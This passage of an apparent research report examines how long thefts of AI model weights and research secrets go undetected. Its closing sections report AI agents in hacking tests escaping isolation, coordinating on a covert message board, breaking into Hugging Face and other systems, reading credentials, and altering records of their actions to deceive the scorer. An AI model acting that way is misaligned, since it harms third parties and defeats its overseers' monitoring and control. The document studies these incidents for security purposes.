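Banerjee gives several reasons why a state would keep a stolen model to itself. A country such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut the original developer's prices, so selling access would earn little. Posting the files would harm the state's diplomatic relations and prompt the victim to tighten its security, which could stop the thief from getting back in. The state could still use the model for surveillance or weapons work, or to speed up its own AI research. These are arguments from a short blog post, not findings about real thefts, but they fit how intelligence services usually protect a source.

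The thief might still publish text that the model wrote, such as propaganda. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a test for whether text came from a particular model. The developer makes several copies of the model by repeating the last part of its training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original unusually well compared with the copies. On a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, but in a quarter of trials it was above 0.06. In experiments with tiny models, the test lost its power once the thief had fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original training used. Each copy would also cost about $780,000 if the developer repeated the last 1% of a $78 million training run, the estimated cost for GPT-4.

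Even a perfect result would prove little about a model that is on sale, because anyone with an account could have produced the text. It would point to theft only if the developer had never released the model. A developer therefore has a good chance of recognising its model if the thief posts the files or sells access, but hardly any if a state keeps the model private. In that case, the developer would probably have to learn of the theft from a defector or a friendly intelligence service.

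### Secrets that leave without a file

Research secrets are even harder to trace than weights. In their RAND study, published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing them. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six. One of the new ones is digital: an attacker poisons training data so that a model later passes on secrets. The other five are:

- using what a former employee knows
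- drawing out an employee in conversation, which spies call elicitation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a recording device inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

None of these five requires sending anything across the company's network. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An employee who falls for elicitation may not realise that they have given anything away. Eavesdropping can also leave no trace. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not find the device until 1952. Researchers showed in 2014 that they could recover speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet vibrating in the room. Even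 when an intruder uses a computer, as one did to read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, the log may show a login but not what the intruder remembered.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, a ban on removable drives and software that flags unusual behaviour by staff. Level 4 includes soundproofed rooms and strict rules on foreign travel. Level 5 restricts work on the most sensitive secrets to approved sites cut off from outside networks, where staff might even live. The 20 experts RAND consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the physical measures were worth the cost,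 while most from intelligence work thought them essential against states.

Most of these measures make a leak less likely, but few would reveal one afterwards. Compartments help an investigation somewhat, because they leave fewer people to question. The nearest equivalent of a planted passphrase is the "canary trap", which RAND places at level 4. A company gives each group a document with a different false detail, and if one of the details turns up elsewhere, the company knows which version leaked. This can catch someone who copies the document, but probably not someone who explains the idea in their own words.

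### Theft, rediscovery or memory

If a rival starts using a method that a company thought only it had, the rival may have stolen the method, worked it out independently or hired someone who remembered it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two properties of a secret that affect how much the company can infer about a theft. One is observability, the extent to which outsiders can detect the method from the product. The secret gives poor evidence of theft whether observability is high or low. If a company can see its method in a rival's product, the rival may have seen it in the company's own product rather than stolen it. If the method leaves no visible trace, the company will probably never learn that a rival is using it.

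A research secret's shelf life depends partly on how soon someone else makes the same discovery, which RAND says can take anything from weeks to years. To use invented figures, suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has stolen a method, and that a rival who had stolen it would be 90% likely to use it visibly within a year. If an honest rival had a 45% chance of finding and visibly using the method in that year, seeing it in the rival's product raises the probability of theft only to about 9.5%. If an honest rival had only a 1% chance, the probability rises to about 83%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the discovery was, and the company and its rival will disagree about that.

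Former employees are the hardest case. The experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit them. AI researchers change employers often and take what they have learned with them, including a sense of which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may not realise that some of what they know belongs to their old employer. US trade-secret law allows independent discovery and the study of a rival's product, so a company has to show how its secret got out, not just that someone else has it. Prosecutors convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google employee, partly because they could show a jury the files he had copied. They would have had much less evidence against an engineer who had memorised a training method and described it to a new employer.

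## How long intruders and spies go unnoticed

No theft of a frontier developer's weights has been confirmed, so there is no direct measure of how long one would go unnoticed. The closest evidence comes from statistics on ordinary break-ins and from cases in which spies stole valuable code or designs from companies.

### What the published figures measure

Mandiant, which is part of Google, investigates break-ins for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks the firm worked on during 2025. The median detection lag, which the report calls dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

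The victim's own staff were the first to find evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. Someone who steals weights to use them has no reason to contact the victim, so that last group is a poor guide to weight theft. Without it, victims noticed about 60% of cases themselves, and an outsider told them of about 40%. Victims who heard from an outsider found out after a median of 25 days, compared with nine for those who noticed on their own.

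IBM's annual study of the cost of data breaches gives a much longer lag. The 2026 edition surveyed 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). They took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Only the 183 days are a detection lag, although summaries tend to lead with the total of 247. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the total rose by 2.5%, the first increase after five years of improvement.

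Mandiant's figure of 14 days and IBM's of 183 can both be right, because Mandiant reports a median and IBM a mean. A few very long intrusions can raise a mean without moving the median. If a company finds nine breaches after 14 days each and a tenth after 1,704 days (more than four and a half years), the median is 14 days and the mean is 183. Their methods also differ, with Mandiant's investigators working out the dates from evidence on the victim's machines and IBM relying on organisations' survey responses.

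Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has by far the largest sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. The report is more useful here for explaining which breaches are included in such datasets than for measuring how long they went unnoticed.

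### Breaches that never enter the statistics

Investigators can measure how long an intrusion went unnoticed only after someone discovers it. Verizon acknowledges that victims don't yet know about many breaches, that they don't report many others, and that it is less likely to receive data on classified breaches. It puts the random error in its breach figures at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for breaches its contributors never heard about.

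Leaving out the operations that victims never discover can make the median lag much shorter. Suppose victims eventually discover 60 out of 100 spying operations, with a median lag of 122 days, and never discover the other 40. The median for all 100 is the time by which victims have discovered 50, or five-sixths of the 60. If each of the 60 has the same chance of discovery on every day it remains hidden, that takes 122 × log₂ 6, or about 315 days. If victims discover fewer than half of the operations, the median operation is never discovered.

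Ransomware also lowers the published median. Criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand payment have to reveal themselves, and the attacker was the first to tell the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, though Verizon acknowledges that such a common crime may be over-represented.

The median therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 60 of 100 intrusions are ransomware attacks that victims discover after five days, and 40 are espionage that they discover after 122, the median is five days. If the numbers were reversed, the median would be 122 days, even though companies had become no worse at noticing either kind. In 2025, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under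 false identities.

Lost records can make the time before detection look shorter than it was. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days. An investigator with only the remaining logs may be able to show that an intruder was there for three months, but not that they arrived a year earlier.

All three publishers sell security services, and their advice sometimes reflects it. Mandiant recommends Google's framework for securing AI, and Verizon suggests that companies with remote equipment consider private mobile networks, which it sells. Long detection times help sell monitoring, but security firms also like to show that companies that follow their advice are improving, so it is hard to say which way the commercial interest biases the numbers. Mandiant's sample is a bigger problem, because its clients already had reason to suspect a break-in and could afford to investigate it.

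### Spies and planted employees

Mandiant found a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage alone, nearly nine times the overall figure. This is a better starting point for estimating how long a theft of model weights might go unnoticed, but it leaves out operations that were never discovered.

Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder hidden access, lasted much longer, an average of 393 days. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, explains in *M-Trends 2026* that spies can stay this long because they install the program on routers and other network devices that cannot run ordinary security software. It also runs in the device's memory, leaves few traces and often survives a clean-up. Kutscher points out that a company with 90 days of logs can't tell how such an intruder got in or reconstruct everything they did.

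A frontier developer could learn that a spy had been in its network for a year and still be unable to tell whether the spy had taken the weights. Mandiant warns that a victim without forensic proof may have to assume the worst and disclose that. Verizon's review of 2025 includes a similar intrusion at F5, a maker of networking products, where a state-backed group had long-term access to development systems and took source code and details of unpublished security flaws.

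The North Korean workers also went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. They apply for remote jobs under stolen identities, often with the help of local accomplices who host their laptops. Verizon roughly estimates there are a few thousand of them, and says some employers were surprised to learn that their best recent hires were impostors. Most seem to be after the wages, and Verizon could not substantiate suggestions that they also let state hackers in. But other researchers have seen them move towards AI jobs, and an impostor at a frontier developer would have a genuine login and a plausible reason to use it.

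Genuine employees who abuse their access account for a small share of known breaches. Verizon puts intentional misuse at just under 4%, most of it for convenience, such as emailing work home. It considers these breaches very hard to detect as they happen, but employers have caught many of them simply by reviewing the activity of people with sensitive access when they resign or lose their jobs. Because this review happens only when someone leaves, an employee who copies files and then stays for two years may go unnoticed for that long.

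### Four thefts

Four well-documented cases show how victims find out, which is hard to tell from the statistics. The details come from court records or the accounts of people involved.

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, had intruders in its network by 2000 at the latest. They used passwords stolen from seven senior people, including the chief executive, to download technical papers, research reports and business plans. In 2004 an employee noticed that an executive seemed to have downloaded an unusual set of documents, and the executive knew nothing about it. Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, later told the Wall Street Journal that the company changed the passwords and did little else. He believed the intruders kept their access until at least 2009, the year Nortel filed for bankruptcy. The newspaper published the story in February 2012.

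Much of this rests on Shields's word. A former chief executive told the newspaper that the people who looked into the matter had not considered it a real issue. If so, that supports Shields's main complaint. Someone at Nortel had noticed the theft, but the company didn't grasp how serious it was, so the theft continued after it was discovered.

Google noticed its intruders much faster. On 12 January 2010, it announced that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora and traced it back to mid-2009, so the intruders could have been inside Google for anywhere from days to about six months. The New York Times later reported that they had taken software behind Google's password system in a theft that lasted less than two days.

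Google also found that the attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies, and said it was notifying them. Some of these companies may have first learned of the attack from Google. Adobe announced an attack on the same day as Google and said it had learned of it on 2 January. Most of the others never said publicly that they had been targeted. Morgan Stanley was identified as a target in 2011, when hackers published emails stolen from a security contractor.

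American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, wrote control software for wind turbines made by its largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel. According to US prosecutors, Sinovel recruited an American Superconductor engineer in Austria, Dejan Karabasevic, who copied the source code in March 2011. Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries that spring, which was a warning sign, but customers cancel orders for many reasons. In June, American Superconductor's engineers tested a turbine in China with software that should have shut it down at the end of the test. The blades kept turning, and the engineers worked out that the turbine was running an altered copy of their code.

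American Superconductor publicly disclosed the theft in September 2011, when it began legal action in China. An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic that month, and a US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. By then, American Superconductor had lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, according to the Justice Department.

The fourth case happened at Google, a frontier developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, uploaded confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account from May 2022 until the following spring. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he was working with two Chinese AI companies, one of which he had founded.

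Google noticed a further upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of his own company. Its staff locked his laptop, searched his network activity logs and found the earlier uploads. They also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The public learned of the case on 6 March 2024, when prosecutors announced the charges. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

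| Case | Theft began | Victim noticed | Public learned | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | 2000 or earlier | 2004, through an employee | February 2012 | 4 years or more | About 8 years |
| Google, Operation Aurora | Between mid-2009 and December 2009 | Mid-December 2009, through its own monitoring | 12 January 2010 | Days to about 6 months | About 4 weeks |
| American Superconductor | March 2011 | June 2011, through its engineers in China | September 2011 | About 3 months | About 3 months |
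| Google, Linwei Ding | May 2022 | Late December 2023, through an internal investigation | 6 March 2024 | About 19 months | About 2 months |

In the Ding case, the table counts from the discovery of the main theft. About three weeks before that discovery, Google had noticed the smaller upload that came after the main theft.

Four cases are too few to give a typical lag, and they are unusual because the public knows about them. A prosecutor needs a victim who noticed the theft and can prove what the thief took. Thefts that left no evidence would not appear in court records.

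In two of the four cases, a decisive clue came from the thief's behaviour outside the victim's network. Sinovel ran the stolen code on a turbine that its supplier's engineers could examine, and Ding promoted his company at a public event. A state that used stolen weights in secret would leave no such clue. The victim would have to rely on signs of unusual activity inside the company, which is the kind of evidence that exposed the intruders at Nortel and in the Aurora attack.

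### Time to copy a model

Almost all of these lags are long enough for a thief to copy a model. At one gigabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours, so even a company that noticed within a day would be too late. An egress limit slows the copying, but it would have to be below about 6.6 megabits per second for the copying to take more than 14 days. The limit would have to be about 0.76 megabits per second to outlast the median espionage case of 122 days, and about 0.24 to outlast an average BRICKSTORM case.

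This comparison is slightly unfair to the defender, because dwell time starts when the intruder enters the network, and the intruder may then need weeks or months to find the weights and get access to them. A spy who spent 100 of the 122 days on this would have to copy at about 4.2 megabits per second to take a terabyte in the remaining 22. An insider who already has access can start copying on the first day.

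The lags also matter because the best closed models are less than a year ahead of freely available ones. A company that takes 122 days to notice a theft has lost at least a third of that lead before it can warn anyone, and one that takes as long as in the Ding case has lost all of it.

### Whether frontier developers should do better

Frontier developers have more money for security than most of the companies in these statistics, and they can hire their own investigators, which may save time. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says IBM found that internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers. Some of that difference may be because companies call in outsiders for the hardest cases.

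A better reason for optimism is that AI developers have fewer critical files to watch than Nortel did. Nortel's secrets were spread over thousands of documents that executives and engineers had good reasons to open. A developer has a few very large weight files, and if staff rarely read them directly, an outsider copying a complete set should stand out far more than someone downloading business plans.

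AI could also improve the monitoring. In the Ding case, Google reconstructed uploads from 19 months earlier, so it had recorded the theft but had not recognised it. An AI system that reviewed every unusual transfer might have flagged in May 2022 that an engineer was turning notes full of confidential material into PDFs and sending them to a personal account. These transfers are easy to single out in hindsight, however, and the system would also have raised many false alarms.

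Attackers also use AI. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had caught misusing its models for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical user sought help with about 15 techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers use familiar methods faster, which should favour a well-prepared defender, but warned that this conclusion could soon be out of date. Five months after the data ended, an AI agent carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face.

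The main argument against expecting frontier developers to notice intruders sooner is that they attract stronger attackers. Criminals seeking quick payment dominate the overall statistics and keep the median at 14 days. For a developer worried about its weights, the better comparison is the median for espionage victims, which was 122 days. Many of those victims presumably had capable security teams too. High-tech companies were the largest group in Mandiant's investigations, at 17%, according to Kutscher.

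Developers' systems also change quickly, which makes unusual activity harder to spot. A new cluster, a new cloud partner or a few hundred new employees can each change normal traffic patterns within weeks. The growing use of AI tools adds to the problem in every company. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI services on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that source code was the most common type of data they sent to unapproved services. Someone stealing code in small pieces could easily look like an employee using a chatbot.

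Copies of the weights held by other companies are another weakness. Third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30%. According to Baker Donelson, IBM found that breaches of data stored in several places took 256 days to identify and contain, nine more than the average, which suggests that scattering data delays a company's response only a little. But that comparison covers ordinary business data and does not separate a company's own sites from those of its partners.

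Google's two cases are the best evidence, because it had money, expertise and extensive logs in both. It caught a foreign intrusion within six months, and perhaps within days, but took about 19 months to discover what Ding had done. Ding took documents rather than weights, and his lawyers argued at trial that thousands of employees could open them, so Google may well guard its weights more closely. Still, the cases suggest that a frontier developer's advantages help much more against an outsider who has to move a very large file than against an employee with permission to read what he steals.

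It seems reasonable to expect the best developers to notice within days or weeks if an outsider copies weights from a closely monitored store. If a spy gets in through a router or a hosting partner, 122 days is a better guess, and an unknown share of cases may never be discovered. A theft of research secrets may take even longer to notice. Ding took files for about a year, then stopped for several months before a new upload drew Google's attention.

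## What AI companies noticed and whom they told, 2023 to 2026

Three incidents at frontier developers are public in enough detail to trace by date. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's staff forum. In April 2026 outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model without permission. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. None is a confirmed theft of weights, but in each case a company had to notice that something was wrong, work out what it was and decide whom to tell, as it would after one.

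### OpenAI's staff forum, 2023

In 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker stole details of how OpenAI designs its AI but did not get into the systems where it builds and stores its models, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024).

At a meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told the whole staff about a break-in. They also told the board, but not the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency. The New York Times made the break-in public on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. By then OpenAI had known for at least 14 months. Press reports date the break-in only to early 2023, so OpenAI could have taken up to about four months to detect it.

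SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* gives the company's reasons for staying silent. The hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and OpenAI did not consider the breach a national security threat because it had concluded that the hacker was one person with no known link to a foreign government.

A company could use the same point about customers to justify silence about stolen weights, since a thief can take a whole model without taking any customer records. The point about national security depended on OpenAI's own judgement of who the hacker was. The FBI is better placed to judge whether someone works for a foreign state, but it couldn't judge a case it hadn't heard about. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but "no known link" is weak reassurance because a competent intelligence service would try to hide any link.

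Some employees, however, worried that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* reports that he said the company had dismissed him for leaking other information and had done so for political reasons. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation".

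The company had noticed the theft, recognised it and told its managers, which completed the first four steps towards disclosure. It then decided not to take the last two. Any employee at the April meeting could have told a journalist, yet the story took more than a year to come out. A theft known only to a dozen security staff and executives could presumably stay secret for much longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

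On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, which only a limited number of companies were to test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration and said the group had used the model regularly but not for hacking.

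One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group also used information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, the training-data supplier. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic said that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The phrase "a report" suggests that Anthropic heard about the access from outside, perhaps when Bloomberg asked for comment, though it may already have noticed something. That month, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that vendors' contractors had misused a model key. This may have been the same incident, in which case Anthropic found out only because someone told it.

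The detection and disclosure lags total 14 days. Nearly all of that was detection lag if Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg, but if it noticed earlier, it knew about the access for part of that time without disclosing it.

The Mythos case is an imperfect guide to a weight theft. The group used the model repeatedly, and every request ran on machines that Anthropic or its vendor could monitor, whereas a thief needs to copy the weights only once. That should have made the Mythos access easier to notice. But a terabyte leaving the network would stand out more than a few extra people typing questions, who look much like ordinary users. The biggest difference is that somebody showed the access to a journalist, which an intelligence service would not do.

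### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026

The third incident is by far the best documented, because both companies published detailed accounts. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August 2026. In the weeks before the attack, it had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task through many steps without supervision. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI describes what the models did next as unintended.

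| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in a training run reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that stopping was not required |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal system | Responders found that intruding agents had administrator access, and took the system offline |
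| 6 July | OpenAI finished its repairs | It reported the flaw to the software's maker |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI did not |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice | It had also told law enforcement |
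| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A third alert reached OpenAI | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | It informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned who was responsible | OpenAI published its first account |

The decision on 27 June is the most instructive part of this record because the monitoring and the first investigation had both worked, but responders misjudged how serious the activity was. They knew which test it came from, and that the agents were using an internal system to leave one another messages and move around the network. A hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff had an innocent explanation. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals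 could have prompted an earlier response.

The knowledge also did not reach the right people. OpenAI's report says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Yet an internal team had seen it in use around 26 May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the message board during the July repairs, so the staff doing that work evidently knew about it. The agents built another within two days of the restart.

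OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. The two organisations counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the program that scored the test.

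Hugging Face noticed much sooner than OpenAI did. In a notice published on a Thursday, it said that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The attack had begun the Saturday before, so detection took two to four days. The company credits an AI system that sorts through security alerts and connects related ones. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds, from the company's later report, that several tools had produced signals during the attack but nothing raised their priority as it should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

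At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responding on the same day is quick by most companies' standards, but a connection of one gigabit per second could copy two terabytes in five and a half hours.

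OpenAI and Hugging Face each had evidence that the other needed, and they discovered the link between their investigations by talking to each other. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had collected, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which cites a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

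### Reuters' account and OpenAI's

Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report published a few days after OpenAI's announcement. Citing people familiar with the investigation, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. Staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about the attack, around 20 July.

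An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not name any. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes a statement in which the company said "speculative details" were circulating and promised a technical report.

When that report appeared a month later, it supported Reuters on the main point. OpenAI dates its discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's notice and a week after the attack ended. The accounts differ on smaller points. Reuters could not establish why staff had started reading the logs. OpenAI says the alert of 19 July prompted them, with no sign at first of a connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI also mentions its enquiry as a customer on 17 July, which Reuters did not. Reuters put the first escape attempt at about 9 July, while OpenAI dates internet access to 8 July and describes earlier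 episodes in May and June. OpenAI's version is in some respects worse for the company, because it adds the sighting in May and the alert that staff set aside in June.

That makes the report more believable on those points, since a company has little reason to invent a missed warning. But outsiders have checked only parts of the report. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the decision of 27 June and the response of 19 to 21 July. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

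OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of realising that its models were responsible, but took much longer to give the details. A week after the first announcement, it had added seven bullet points, which revealed that the agents had got into a total of four accounts on four services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that OpenAI still had not said when it realised its models were responsible. OpenAI gave that date, 20 July, in its conference talk on 5 August, according to Willison's timeline. It published the full technical report three weeks later, 36 days after the first announcement.

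Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site on 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed that day's event. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went beyond what the report described, but they found no sign that it had led to a breach or to the July attack.

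Other outsiders traced further activity to OpenAI's agents, on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had made them public. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI employees learned that their AI was responsible for the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. So OpenAI did not find everything its models had done, even though the whole company was investigating under worldwide attention.

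### What companies found once they looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own tests, which record step by step what its models did. It began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and had disclosed three incidents by 31 July, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Claude models had reached real systems at three organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. One got into a live database, one published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and one scanned about 9,000 targets.

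In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts to find the four cases, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). That is one case in about 120 million transcripts. If a search program wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million, it would raise about 481 false alarms in addition to flagging the four real cases. A team could check those 485 transcripts by hand in a few days, but it would first have to decide to run the search.

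Meta also said that one or more of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Its disclosure came within about five weeks of OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In October, Anthropic described another episode, from a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used fake identities to submit malicious code to the software site GitHub, and that the company called the behaviour severe.

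Anthropic had not noticed the evidence of its first three cases, though it was already in the company's records when OpenAI made its announcement. Anthropic then found it in about a week of searching. Similarly, Google had Linwei Ding's uploads in its logs for 19 months without noticing them. This suggests that one company's disclosure of a weight theft could help others discover thefts of their own, if the company described the signs well enough for them to search their records.

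Another incident came closer to a real test of detection. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers from a group called Cathedral used AI agents to reach Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The data they reached included meeting notes, pay details and staff messages, but no source code or weights. Anthropic says its monitoring had caught some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day, according to a second-hand summary of the company's statement in *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

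If that is accurate, Anthropic noticed at least part of an intrusion within a day. The phrase "some of the activity" does not show how much it missed, and companies may monitor business systems more or less closely than stored weights. A hacker also took staff messages from OpenAI in 2023, so an intruder who reaches such messages may find research secrets without accessing a model.

### The lags side by side

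The Hugging Face incident has two rows in the table because the victim and the company responsible discovered it separately. OpenAI's lag is counted from 8 July, when its agents reached the internet after the repairs. It would be about 55 days if counted from the first sighting around 26 May.

| Incident | Detection lag | Disclosure lag to the public | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Up to about 4 months | At least 14 months, through the press | Probably OpenAI |
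| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Up to 14 days | Up to 14 days; the two lags total 14 | Possibly an outsider |
| Hugging Face, as the victim, July 2026 | 2 to 4 days | 1 to 3 days | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, as OpenAI discovered it | 12 days | 1 day | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | Unknown | At most 8 days | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement |

How long disclosure takes also depends on who is told. OpenAI's employees heard about the forum breach within months at most, while the FBI apparently heard nothing from the company before the newspaper story. In July 2026, Hugging Face told law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

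### What known cases can and cannot show

Like the older espionage cases, every incident in the table became public, so the table cannot show how often incidents stay hidden. A theft that a company noticed and concealed would appear only if someone revealed it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the public hears of every incident that a company discloses, but of only a share *q* of those that companies conceal. On average, each concealed incident that becomes known then stands for 1/*q* incidents. The forum breach is one concealed case and the Hugging Face attack is one disclosed case, which would put the share that companies conceal at

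(1/*q*) / (1/*q* + 1) = 1/(1 + *q*).

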